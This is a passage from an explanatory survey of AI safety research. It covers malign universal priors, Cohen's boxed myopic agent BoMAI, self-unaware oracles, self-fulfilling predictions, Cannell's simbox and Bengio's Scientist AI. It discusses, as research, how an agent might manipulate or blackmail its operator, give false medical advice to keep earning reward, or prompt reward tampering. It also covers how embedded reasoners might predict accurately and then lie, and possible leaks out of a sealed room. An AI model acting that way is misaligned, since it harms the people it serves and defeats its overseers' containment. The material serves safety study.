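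Suppose, as Christiano does, that physics takes n bits to describe and a good fast approximation of it takes N, where N is far larger than n. A learner that considers the approximation directly needs N bits to describe it. A program containing a scientist needs only about n bits for the physics, and then works out the approximation. With the invented figures used earlier, 2,000 bits for physics and a million for the rough model of the operator, this saves nearly a million bits. The speed penalty on the scientist's thinking would have to be that large to cancel the advantage.

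The disagreement then shifted to how much slower the aliens would be. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life inside a program causes an extreme slowdown, and 97% confident that the extra steps needed to run a method on a simulated machine would at least double the running time. Christiano replied that a single flaw in the simulated physics could let the aliens run their code directly on the underlying machine, with no slowdown. Dai and Christiano eventually agreed that this would work only on some machines. Designers may therefore be able to prevent this by choosing a machine on which it wouldn't work.

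Cohen also argued that a program could do science without having goals. The methods that have been most useful to people tend to have short descriptions, and a plain search procedure might be shorter than one with goals and a plan to turn on its operators. Christiano asked for a concrete procedure that no goal-directed reasoner would beat on both length and speed. Cohen mentioned heuristic search but did not specify an algorithm. Christiano found a speed penalty convincing only if it was so steep that length hardly mattered, because it would then rule out all reasoning.

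Cohen thought that teams of simulated reasoners with a fiftieth of the total weight might steer an agent that averages over all its models. They couldn't combine their weight against Cohen's agent, which uses only its most probable model.

### Later answers

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* is a later debate about whether the beings could understand the prior well enough to exploit it. The prior runs every program, including the one the beings live in, so they can't reproduce the whole calculation. For the argument to work, understanding the prior well enough to influence it has to take much less computing power than using it. One participant doubted that such a gap exists. Another replied that such gaps are very common, because most problems can be solved by several methods that need very different amounts of computing power. That is a fair general point, but it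 doesn't show that an efficient method exists for this problem.

Another response accepts the argument but denies that anything is wrong. On this view, the universal prior is a correct way to reason. If it gives real weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should too, and acting on that belief is not a mistake. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts its author's earlier support for this view.

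The discussion also includes an attempt to define an attack. Suppose an agent lives in the real world, and a being with different goals lives in a much simpler one. The being is malign with respect to the agent if the agent gives more weight to the world in which the being simulates the agent's observations than to the real world. The being has a reason to run the simulation only if the agent takes the possibility of being simulated seriously, so an agent that ignored this possibility would remove the incentive. It is hard to see how an agent could do this, because the decision to distrust its beliefs would have to rest on a belief.

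All of this concerns idealised learners that consider every program. A trained network has limited memory and performs a limited number of operations for each output, so it can't contain a simulation of a universe or of a civilisation evolving inside one. These limits act like a very steep penalty on time and space. They push a network towards something like the rough model of the operator, but they don't stop it from learning the short rule that makes such a model wide.

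## Can a prior make an agent ignore the outside world?

The program in the sealed room is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Its designers wanted it to be unambitious, with no motive to gain power outside the room. That would make it unusual, since more power helps with almost any goal. Cohen and colleagues presented the design at the AAAI conference in 2020 and extended it in a journal article the next year. Both papers use a prior that penalizes a world-model only for the memory it needs during an episode.

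### The room, the door and the mentor

The door locks when the operator starts an episode. The computer has no network connection, and each episode has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer records a reward of zero for each remaining step, and then the door unlocks.

The design fails if information leaks out during an episode, so Cohen and colleagues sketch a room to prevent that. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the apparatus. They put the risk to the operator well below that of coal mining. They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, as a possible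 leak, but a person blocks only about one every few years. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter would still not trust such a box, because a superintelligent program might understand physics better than the people who built it. Cohen thought an unknown channel was very unlikely, given how little energy a person and a computer have.

BoMAI does not explore by itself. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses every action while the program learns from the results. Cohen explained that the self-directed methods of exploration he had considered were unsafe, because a curious enough agent would have to try killing everyone in case that turned out to be a cheat code. At the start of each episode, the mentor takes over with probability

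p = min(1, η × expected information gain)

Here η is a positive constant, and the information gain is the expected shift in the program's beliefs about the world and the mentor if the mentor runs the episode. If η is 2 and the information gain is 0.1, the mentor takes over with probability 0.2.

The program's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so the program can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of the squares of these probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would meet that condition, and the mentor would then run only about 14 of the first million episodes on average. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the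 mentor's true policy are among the candidates the program considers. The designers expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, because it would learn everything it can from its observations, but they offer this as speculation.

### Why the room is not enough

The room determines what BoMAI's actions can actually do, but BoMAI plans with a model it has to learn. Such a model can fit all the data and still give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world, as the wide model does.

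Hiding the outside world from the program would not help much. The operator comes back to each episode with new knowledge and problems, so a capable program would work out that an outside world exists.

Cohen and colleagues draw a general lesson from this. Researchers often diagram which events can influence which others to work out what an agent has reason to control. Even if a diagram of the real causes shows no reason for concern, the agent may still behave in worrying ways, because it acts on the causes in its model. The design therefore needs a prior that favours models in which the agent cannot benefit from the outside world.

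### A machine with two work tapes

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by following a finite set of rules. The machine alternates between two phases, and the phase determines which tapes it can use.

| Tape | Purpose | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tape | supplies BoMAI's actions in order | advances one action at a time | advancing it starts the next episode |
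| Noise tape | supplies random bits | available | available |
| Output tape | receives the predicted observations and rewards | available | locked |
| Short work tape, with ℓ cells | memory | available | available |
| Unlimited work tape | memory | locked in place | available |

At each step of an episode, the machine reads an action, computes with the short tape, and writes the observation and reward it predicts. After the last step, the output tape locks and the unlimited tape becomes available. The machine can then use as much memory as it needs to compute what happens outside, such as what the operator does at home and learns before coming back. When it reads the first action of the next episode, the unlimited tape locks again.

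Suppose a model predicts that the reward is the score the operator types. During the episode, it only needs to track the room, which has a limited number of possible configurations, so a short tape of fixed length is enough. It can leave its representation of the outside world as it was when the door closed and update it after the episode. This loses no accuracy, because nothing that happens in the room can affect the outside world before the door opens.

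The wide model returns whatever number is in the computer's memory a year later. It has to write its last reward before the episode phase ends, so it must first simulate that year, including the operator, the people the operator meets and whatever they do to the computer. The unlimited tape is still locked, so the whole simulation has to fit on the short tape.

The prior then makes a longer short tape expensive. In the 2020 version,

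w(model) ∝ (weight of the machine's rules) × β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. The paper leaves the first factor open, apart from a technical condition. The 2021 version fills it in and changes the measure of space:

w(model) ∝ β^Space / (S² × N), with Space = ℓ + log₂ S

S is the number of internal states the machine can be in, and N is the number of different machines with that many states. Doubling S counts as one extra cell, because the machine can use which half of its states it is in to store one more bit. Moving a model's memory from the tape into its rules, which is similar to the lookup-table trick that made Cohen's first prior fail, therefore doesn't avoid the penalty.

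As an example, let β be 0.5, and suppose the wide model needs 40 more cells than the local model but is otherwise equally simple. Its prior weight is smaller by a factor of

0.5^40 ≈ 9.1 × 10^(−13)

The local model starts with about 1.1 trillion times the weight of the wide one, and that ratio stays the same while both fit the data equally well. Forty cells can hold only about five letters of ordinary text, and simulating a year of outside events would presumably take far more memory.

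However, this advantage is only 40 bits, so the two models start with equal weight if the local model's rules take 40 more bits to describe. With β = 0.25, the penalty per cell is two bits instead of one, so the local model would still start 40 bits ahead despite its longer rules. With β = 0.999, the 40 cells would reduce the wide model's weight by only about 4%.

### What "benign" means

To prove something about all possible models, Cohen and colleagues need a way to tell which ones are safe. They compare each model's predicted rewards with events in the real world. They can't look for a street or an operator in a model's internal workings, because an accurate model may contain nothing that a person would recognise.

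In their terms, a feature is any rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the state of the world. The score the operator has just typed is a feature, and so is the number the memory will hold next year. A world-model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the real values of the feature. An agent that maximises the reward predicted by such a model therefore maximises that feature in the world.

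A model is benign if the feature it models does not depend on any outside event that the current episode's actions influence. A model of the typed score is therefore benign, while a model of next year's memory contents is not. Wei Dai won one of Cohen's comment prizes for objecting to the word "benign", because a model that meets this definition can still lead BoMAI to manipulate its operator for a higher score. Cohen kept "benign" as a technical term but used "unambitious" in the paper's title.

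### The assumption and the theorem

The result depends on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption. Informally, it takes more memory to model the room and the changing outside world than to model the room alone. Formally, any model that is not benign, but is accurate enough about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour, uses more space than a perfectly accurate model. "Accurate enough" is a demanding standard because it limits the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones for every event in the whole future, so a model that makes the same small error in every episode doesn't qualify.

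Given this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0

The proof first shows that a severe enough penalty eventually excludes models that use too much memory. It compares a perfectly accurate model, μ, with a weighted average of all the models that use more memory than μ. At some times, this average may give the data observed so far at least c times the probability that μ gives it. By a theorem of Hutter's, the chance that this keeps happening forever is at most 1/c. As β shrinks, every larger model loses weight relative to μ, until μ starts with more than c times their combined weight. The chance that larger models keep returning to the top rank forever is then less than 1/c, and shrinking β further makes this chance as small as one likes.

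BoMAI's most probable model eventually becomes accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. The most probable model also eventually uses no more space than μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks. By the assumption, a model that is accurate in this way but not benign must use more space than μ. So if the most probable model is accurate and uses no more space than μ, it must be benign.

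In the online discussion, a commenter wondered whether it might be enough for the agent to believe the room was secure. The theorem requires both a secure room and a prior that leads BoMAI to believe the room is secure. If the room leaked, μ would itself predict rewards that depend on outside events, so it would not be benign. The assumption would then require μ to use more space than itself, which is impossible.

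### How small must β be?

The theorem doesn't give a value for β, but its proof shows how severe the penalty might have to be. Take the 2020 prior, and suppose the weights of all the possible sets of rules add up to 1. Let the rules of the perfectly accurate model have a weight of 2^(−10,000), which matches the invented 10,000-bit universe program in the earlier comparison of priors. All the models that use at least one more cell then have a combined weight of at most

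2^(10,000) × β / (1 − β)

times the accurate model's weight. To push the chance of failure below 1%, the proof needs this number to be under 1/100, so β must be about 2^(−10,007). Each extra cell would then cost about as much as 10,000 bits of program.

If every accurate model that isn't benign needed at least 40 extra cells, the same argument would work with a β of roughly 2^(−250). That would still slow learning greatly. A model that uses a million more cells than a cruder one would start 250 million bits behind. If it saved one bit per episode, it would take 250 million episodes to catch up.

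These figures come from a worst-case argument, and a much milder penalty might work in practice. But designers couldn't calculate a safe value in advance, because they don't know how long the accurate model is or how much extra memory the dangerous alternatives need.

### Ten simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for their assumption in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Gym had a public leaderboard of agents that users had trained. For each task, the researchers picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the number of units in the network's largest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of pixels is a poor measure of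 how much is going on.

| Environment | State dimensions, as listed in the paper | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Network width generally rises with environment size. The networks are 8 to 24 units wide in the three smallest environments and at least 400 units wide in the two largest. The pattern is much weaker in the middle, where the environments with 6, 8 and 11 dimensions all have networks 64 units wide.

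BipedalWalker and its Hardcore version have the same number of dimensions, but the Hardcore network is four times as wide. The Hardcore version adds obstacles, so width may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the size of the environment. The networks for the two LunarLander tasks also differ in width by a factor of two, although the tasks differ only in how the agent controls the engines. Two of the listed environment sizes also look wrong. In Gym's standard versions, Walker2d gives the agent 17 numbers and Ant gives it 111. With those figures, Ant would be by far the largest environment in the table but have a much narrower network than either BipedalWalker task.

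Even a clear trend would be weak evidence for the assumption. These networks choose actions and need not contain a model of their environment. Their programmers also chose the widths, and had no particular reason to minimize them. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption, and say that it doesn't settle the matter. They suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a second one that contains everything in the first and more, but they had found no existing data of that kind.

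### Using the same memory twice

An accurate model has to predict the operator, and operators think about the outside world. David Krueger, an AI researcher, won a prize in the discussion for pointing out that a model might reuse its simulation of a person's thoughts to simulate future events. An operator deciding on a score may be imagining what will happen after the episode. A model that predicts the score well has to represent those thoughts anyway, so part of a wide model's simulation adds no complexity.

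Cohen replied that this defeats the argument only if the reuse is perfect, so that the wide model requires no extra work. He doubted that it would be, because the operator won't imagine every outside event that affects later episodes. But he accepted that a model with only approximate accuracy could save some work this way.

That exchange took place in 2019, when the prior still penalized computing time. The objection seems stronger against a penalty on memory, because the penalty depends only on the length of the short tape, and a machine can erase and reuse the tape's cells. A wide model could predict the operator's reply and then use some of the same cells to estimate whether anyone will tamper with the computer.

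An exact simulation of the coming year would not fit in those cells, but a rough rule such as "someone may later overwrite the score" could. The only extra space needed might then be for some additional internal states. Going from 1,000,000 internal states to 1,001,000 adds about 0.0014 cells under the 2021 measure, which at β = 0.5 lowers the model's weight by 0.1%. The prior would still give more weight to the local model, but mainly because that model has fewer rules. The assumption would also still hold, since any extra space satisfies it, but β would have to be vastly smaller for the theorem to offer much assurance.

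Another commenter described a model that saves computation on actions the agent doesn't take. It computes the results of some actions properly and outputs a reward of 0 for the rest. The selection of which actions get a 0 could steer BoMAI towards any action at least as good as the mentor's best. Cohen answered that if this selection depended on the actions' effects outside the room, his assumption about wasted computation would rule the model out, and if it didn't, the model would be benign. He added that the prior penalized only computation about actions BoMAI actually took, so skipping computation for the others would give the model no advantage.

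The memory version doesn't have that last defence. A perfectly accurate model needs a tape long enough for every situation that could arise in the room, including those that BoMAI never brings about. A model that handles only the usual situations might work with a shorter tape. If such a model were not benign, the Space Requirements Assumption would be false.

The definition of "benign" may also be too broad, because it doesn't limit how contrived a feature can be. One such feature is "the typed score, or 1 if the operator has decided to alter the memory". The operator makes that decision inside the room, so a model of this feature counts as benign. But if BoMAI planned with that model, it would have a reason to persuade the operator to tamper with the memory. Only failed attempts would lower the model's weight, and Cohen wanted to avoid this kind of dangerous trial and error.

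### Before the guarantee applies

According to the theorem, BoMAI's model eventually becomes benign, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. In the discussion, a commenter asked for a limit, since a single bad episode could be disastrous, but Cohen had none to offer. Christiano's argument that a wrong model can mislead the agent only finitely often has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit how many times or how badly the agent is misled.

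Cohen considered having the mentor run all the early episodes, so that some dangerous models in the 2019 version would have time to lose weight before BoMAI took control. But the proof also requires accurate predictions about BoMAI's own behaviour, and more mentor-led episodes only delay those. There could still be a period when BoMAI is in control and these predictions are not yet accurate. Cohen argued that during this period BoMAI would be dangerous only if it were confused, much like a self-driving car.

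The papers offer an informal reason to expect good behaviour from the start. Opening the door early always ends the rewards for that episode, and the mentor can demonstrate this many times. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI, which never sees the outside world directly, to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. They think this belief is enough to make it unambitious. But the wide model fits those demonstrations too, because nobody tampered with the stored zeros afterwards. The argument about timing is more convincing, since a program that knows very little about the outside world can't plan much there.

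The episodes might also be less separate than they look. One commenter suggested that BoMAI could print something that causes people to run many copies of it later, most of which receive high rewards. If BoMAI can't tell which copy it is, that would raise the reward it expects now. Cohen accepted that a world-model could have this form, but he treated it as another version of the wide model because someone would have to leave the room to start the copies. Such a model would also lose out to other world-models as soon as the real program and a copy received different rewards.

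### An agent nobody can run

BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives to it. Planning would also take a lot of computation, since a 100-step episode with only two possible actions per step has about 10^30 action sequences to compare. A commenter doubted that the resulting agent would be smarter than a group of 10^30 people, who could carry out the same search by hand and would probably find a better method.

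Cohen replied that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with something like the tree search used in game-playing programs. Apart from its prior, BoMAI is an ordinary reinforcement learner, so he saw no reason the general approach should be uncompetitive. He acknowledged that each such shortcut would need its own check, because it might undo the safety result. The papers compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive method for playing board games that came long before programs such as AlphaZero. They leave open how to build the division between the two work tapes into a neural network. Cohen's later work on reward tampering keeps the underlying idea, listing short-sighted agents and secure rooms among the exceptions to its argument.

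### Convincing answers

Even when BoMAI works as intended, it tries to earn high scores from its operator, who may score a wrong answer higher than a right one. Christiano saw this as the main obstacle to competing with less restricted systems, since people would get answers that only look good.

Dai gave an example in which the door makes this worse. An operator describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes and BoMAI gives it, the operator leaves at once and every remaining reward is 0, so BoMAI gets more reward by answering no.

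Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to a perfect score. On this view, the design is safe mainly because it leaves the program an easy way to cheat, and making the operator harder to manipulate would make escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed. He thought BoMAI was safe because it had no goals outside the room, and he expected manipulation to be harder than most useful tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he suggested, designers could add a second person to watch the operator and cancel the episode's rewards at any sign of trouble. They could keep adjusting the set-up because he thought a manipulated operator would not be a catastrophe. Dai was less sure, because each failed adjustment gives the program another chance to find a form of persuasion that spreads beyond the room (see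 "What happens to effects that the model leaves out?").

The papers also raise the possibility of blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high scores, and since it has no interest in the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. Cohen and colleagues think the danger is limited because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. An operator who recognises the threat can therefore defeat it by doing nothing.

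Cohen and colleagues suggest questioning BoMAI repeatedly to get correct answers. A cancer researcher could ask it for a research proposal, test the proposal outside and, if it failed, come back with what they had learned. The researcher could also use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal. Dai pointed out that this argument would be just as carefully designed to sound convincing, so the researcher would need a reply to it, then a reply to the reply, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

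One variant leaves that search to two agents, who debate a yes-or-no question in the same room. The operator decides who wins, and both agents lose if the door opens before the end. Without the room, either agent would have a reason to seek power outside and settle the debate by force. The method assumes that exposing a misleading argument is easier than making one. Dai doubted this, because a person might have weaknesses that one debater could exploit faster than the other could warn about them.

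In another variant, BoMAI aims to make the operator's forecasts as accurate as possible and earns nothing for pleasing the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is, and people later record whether it happened. To keep BoMAI from trying to rig the record, the designers have it predict the entries as a sequence that its actions do not affect. This version needs the room too, because an agent with outside influence could improve the forecasts by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

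## Can a system be kept from modelling its own influence?

The sealed-room design penalises memory, so models in which the agent can profit from the outside world start with little weight (see "Can a prior make an agent ignore the outside world?"). Other proposals use no such penalty. Some try to keep a piece of knowledge out of the system, while others let the system have it but never reward the system for using it. Most of these proposals concern predictors, which only answer questions and influence the world through the people who read the answers.

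That influence can be large. Suppose depositors trust a program that forecasts bank failures. If it forecasts a chance of failure above 50%, they withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99.9% chance of failing. Otherwise, the bank has a 2% chance of failing. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone made it. In this example, forecasts of 2% and 99.9% are also fixed points, meaning they are still correct after people react to them.

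A program scored on what really happens would do better by causing the panic. Its average loss would be 0.14 bits with the 2% forecast, because the outcome is slightly uncertain, but only 0.01 bits with the 99.9% forecast.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, with no concept of itself in its world-model. The oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as text and video from the internet. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know from news reports that an AI project was using that machine, but it would not conclude that it was the project.

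Users couldn't ask such a system for help, because its world-model wouldn't include the fact that it has users. Instead, an interface would search the world-model for, say, the most probable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. The users would then copy what the scientists in the scenario did. Byrnes expected no manipulation or self-preservation from a system whose world-model doesn't represent it as a calculation running in the physical world. The system could still leave out something important, such as a plague caused by the cure, so users would have to ask follow-up questions about the treatment's effects.

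To discover its own influence, the oracle would need to know what it was doing and what happened as a result. Byrnes wanted to block the first by keeping data about the program's own operation separate from its world-model. A commenter suggested blocking the second by removing all traces of the system's effects from its data, but thought this would be very hard. The commenter had worked for a company that scrubbed customer data well enough to meet the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people.

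Another commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said that nobody knows how to build one. A predictor that models its own influence on the world can make better predictions, so a search for accurate predictors may find one that does this. Byrnes had given Solomonoff's ideal predictor as an example of a self-unaware system, but withdrew the example because that predictor selects other programs, and a selected program might be self-aware. The same problem affects the plan to keep two kinds of data apart, because a rule about variables in the training code doesn't limit what the trained network can infer.

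The oracle might also learn about itself the same way it learns about anything else. Suppose its cancer cure makes the news and someone then asks it about Alzheimer's disease. The least improbable scenario in which a cure is found may now be that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The answer then depends on what the system predicts their oracle would say. Byrnes thought it very unlikely that the system would wrongly predict a manipulative oracle, but still recommended asking for a cure found by people with no access to AI oracles.

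### Does a learner get self-knowledge for free?

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that ordinary learning algorithms already lack self-awareness. The post responds to a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about an all-purpose predictor called Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell calls a learner without self-awareness a dualist because it treats data about itself like any other data. A program doesn't understand its own code merely by running it, just as people have brains but still have to study neuroscience to understand them.

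A dualist predictor forecasting its own next forecast would have to simulate itself, including the simulation inside that simulation, and so on. It might avoid this by using a rough model based on how its earlier forecasts turned out. Maxwell also doubted that it would aim for fixed points, which would take the extra step of adding a draft forecast to its input and checking whether the forecast still holds.

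The safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a preference for simple models works against dualism. Once the data contain enough about the predictor to require a model of it, a dualist network holds the same information twice, as the machinery that makes predictions and as a description of that machinery. If each takes a million bits, a network that reuses its own machinery to predict itself can replace the million-bit description with a short instruction, so training should favour it.

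Maxwell objected that a compression program has no special advantage when compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that the comparison fails for modern networks, because training produces nearly everything about how they predict, so the prediction process is part of the model that training simplifies. Maxwell accepted that a predictor might find itself unusually easy to model, but argued that it might still not recognise itself, just as someone can assume that all staplers work alike without thinking they are the same stapler.

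They did not settle this, but Hubinger's argument is reason enough not to rely on dualism as a safeguard. A predictor that can easily compute its own future output can forecast how people will respond to that output, even if it has no concept of "me".

A system's rough model of itself could also cause trouble by being self-fulfilling. A commenter on Maxwell's post imagined a predictor that believes the metal box on your desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The answer affects how well you protect them, and so whether they survive. A low figure would lead you to keep more paper records and buy more paperclips, so the predictor expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling figure. The predictor is the box, so it gives that figure. You then neglect your digital records and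 the forecast comes true, so no later observation corrects the predictor's belief about the box.

### Reaching a fixed point without looking for one

Demski gave an example in which the predictor needs no self-model. Someone often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to follow its answers, which makes their behaviour slightly more regular. The predictor learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the person and the predictor approach a fixed point, although neither is aiming for one.

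The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described a similar process with two outcomes, A and B. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The predictor's model treats A as having a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the prediction. The predictor estimates this probability from past outcomes and chooses each prediction at random according to the estimate. If it predicts A with probability p, A happens with probability 0.99p. The estimate matches the actual probability only when p is 0, so the predictor ends up always predicting B.

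In this example, the drift is extremely slow. A predictor that gives all past rounds equal weight needs about 10^30 times as many rounds to halve its estimate of A. If saying A worked only half the time, four times as many rounds would be enough. Feedback this weak may therefore not matter in practice, but strong feedback could matter within a few rounds of retraining.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, distinguished training on past data from training on the outcomes of a predictor's own forecasts. If a predictor learns only from a fixed set of past questions and answers, its predictions can't change the data used to score it. If its developers let it predict the future and then train it on what happens, training favours predictions that make themselves true. The developers may think they are training an ordinary predictor when the process is closer to reinforcement learning. In the bank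 example, such training would reward the program for causing the panic.

Even a fixed data set doesn't determine what an oracle learns. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines several ways an oracle might be blind to the consequences of its answers, and which of them training is likely to produce.

Maxwell's sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, shows that removing self-awareness may not be enough to prevent them. A system might believe that some predictor is always right. It imagines the predictor announcing X, works out that the announcement would lead to a different result, changes the announcement to match that result, and repeats this until the two agree. The system has then found a fixed point by reasoning about a predictor other than itself. This happens because it believes in a perfect predictor and keeps revising the imagined announcement until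 it is consistent.

### Training worlds that hide their makers

In 2022, Jake Cannell proposed another kind of ignorance, in which agents, rather than predictors, would not know that they were being tested. An agent would grow up with other intelligent agents in a simulated world, which Cannell calls a simbox. Its developers would study how it treated the others, then start again with a new agent in a more demanding world. Only a design that had passed these tests would be trained for use in the real world. The aim is to stop agents from behaving well merely because they know about the tests.

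To achieve this, the developers would have to leave a great deal out of the agent's experience. The simulated world couldn't contain computers, or any other technology that suggests simulations are possible. The developers would instead use magic to test how the agent handles dangerous inventions. Minds in this world would be separate from matter, so the agent couldn't build a thinking machine. It would know nothing about developers or how they might edit its goals. Nearly all human literature might have to be left out too, which would rule out models trained on internet text (see "Do language-model agents leave out the outside world?").

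A reviewer of the proposal wasn't sure that a simulation could be both realistic enough to be informative and restricted enough to be safe. Simulating a small village might reveal that an agent has no concern for others, but testing how it treats outsiders would take a larger society. An agent in a world with few resources might seem less ambitious than it would be in ours. But if the world appeared to offer vast resources, the agent might try to use them and discover that the simulation couldn't supply them. Cannell answered that large populations needn't take much more computing resources, because the agents can share most of their network weights. Developers could also simulate only the parts of the world the agents are observing.

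If the tests succeed, the agents' ignorance is meant to end, because the final version has to learn about the real world to work there. A simbox could therefore provide evidence about an agent's values, but it wouldn't stop the agent from later learning what it can influence. The reviewer also expected some agents to notice when developers changed their goals, but saw no obvious way for them to resist.

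### Forecasting effects without feedback

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, takes a different approach at the research organisation LawZero. LawZero argues that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can acquire goals that nobody intended. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compared the intended predictor to the laws of physics, which imply what will happen without favouring any outcome.

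*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument for this system, called Scientist AI. The co-authors include Michael Cohen, who designed the sealed room. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own outputs. The designers leave out only the feedback, by never using the effects of a prediction to train, reward or select the predictor that made it.

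The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Each published forecast counts as an action from outside that sets a variable in the predictor's model of the world. In the bank example, users could ask for the chance of failure if the program publishes 2%, and again if it publishes 99.9%. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to release. It looks for a value q that satisfies

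q = Q(bank fails | the program publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. Here, both fixed points pass. The code must then choose between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

A guardrail also compares the odds of a specified harm if the program publishes an answer with the odds if it says nothing. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the program says nothing, and a 99.9% chance if the program publishes a forecast of 99.9%. Publishing would multiply the odds of failure by nearly 50,000, so the guardrail would withhold the forecast.

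The effects of today's forecasts may enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations. This could bring back the loop that Demski and Kosoy described, but a predictor that treats publication as an action can learn how much of an outcome its forecasts caused. The pull towards a fixed point then appears in the code that chooses what to publish. Suppose that when a probability q of A is published, people react by making A happen with probability 0.99q. Only q = 0 matches the probability that results from publishing it, so a search for a consistent forecast would return 0. People could notice this and set the code to publish nothing.

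The ban on feedback also covers choosing between versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The ban could be hard to maintain, because companies usually improve a product by keeping the version that worked best for customers.

### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. To define it, they consider ways of relabelling possible worlds that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a relabelling might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ is such a relabelling, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

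Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question y and context x it can handle. Training is consequence-invariant if it would update the relabelled predictor in the corresponding way. A training process that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would fail this test, because it would treat the predictor differently once heads and tails had swapped places.

One example uses a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor forecasts a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward move, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number toward 5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Consequence invariance rules this out, because swapping up and down turns 5 into −5. If the predictor pushes the number up at 3, it has to push it down equally hard at −3, but steering toward 5 requires an upward push at both.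 Keeping the number near 0 would still be allowed, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

The exact Bayesian posterior always has this property, because each of its probabilities is a ratio of prior probabilities, which the relabelling leaves unchanged, and the data lie in the past. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so the designers require the training process to be invariant instead of the finished predictor. They concede that this invariance is hard to test from the outside, and they have not fully worked out how the formal property relates to the informal ban on feedback.

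### The role of short explanations

The designers favour a prior that gives more weight to causal models with short descriptions, partly to discourage the predictor from imitating people. Before training, they convert most text into statements such as "this author claimed that the river flooded", but treat direct measurements and proofs as facts. If a thousand witnesses describe the flood, the single fact that the river flooded can explain their reports more briefly than a separate explanation for each one. The predictor should therefore model the river as well as what people say about it.

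Scientist AI, unlike the sealed-room design, needs a prior that is neutral about what happens after anyone uses its predictions. A preference for short descriptions helps because description length doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad.

Such a prior may still favour short programs that contain scheming reasoners (see "Does simplicity favour leaving out the outside world?"). Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If an explanation containing such an agent dominated, questioning the predictor would reveal it, and the predicted harm would trigger the guardrail. This safeguard works if the explanation predicts its own harmful effects accurately. But in Christiano's argument, the reasoners predict accurately until a critical moment and then lie, so the predictor might report very little danger.

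### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The main safety theorem concerns predictors that training might produce before it reaches the ideal posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The theorem groups predictors by their training loss and shows that

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

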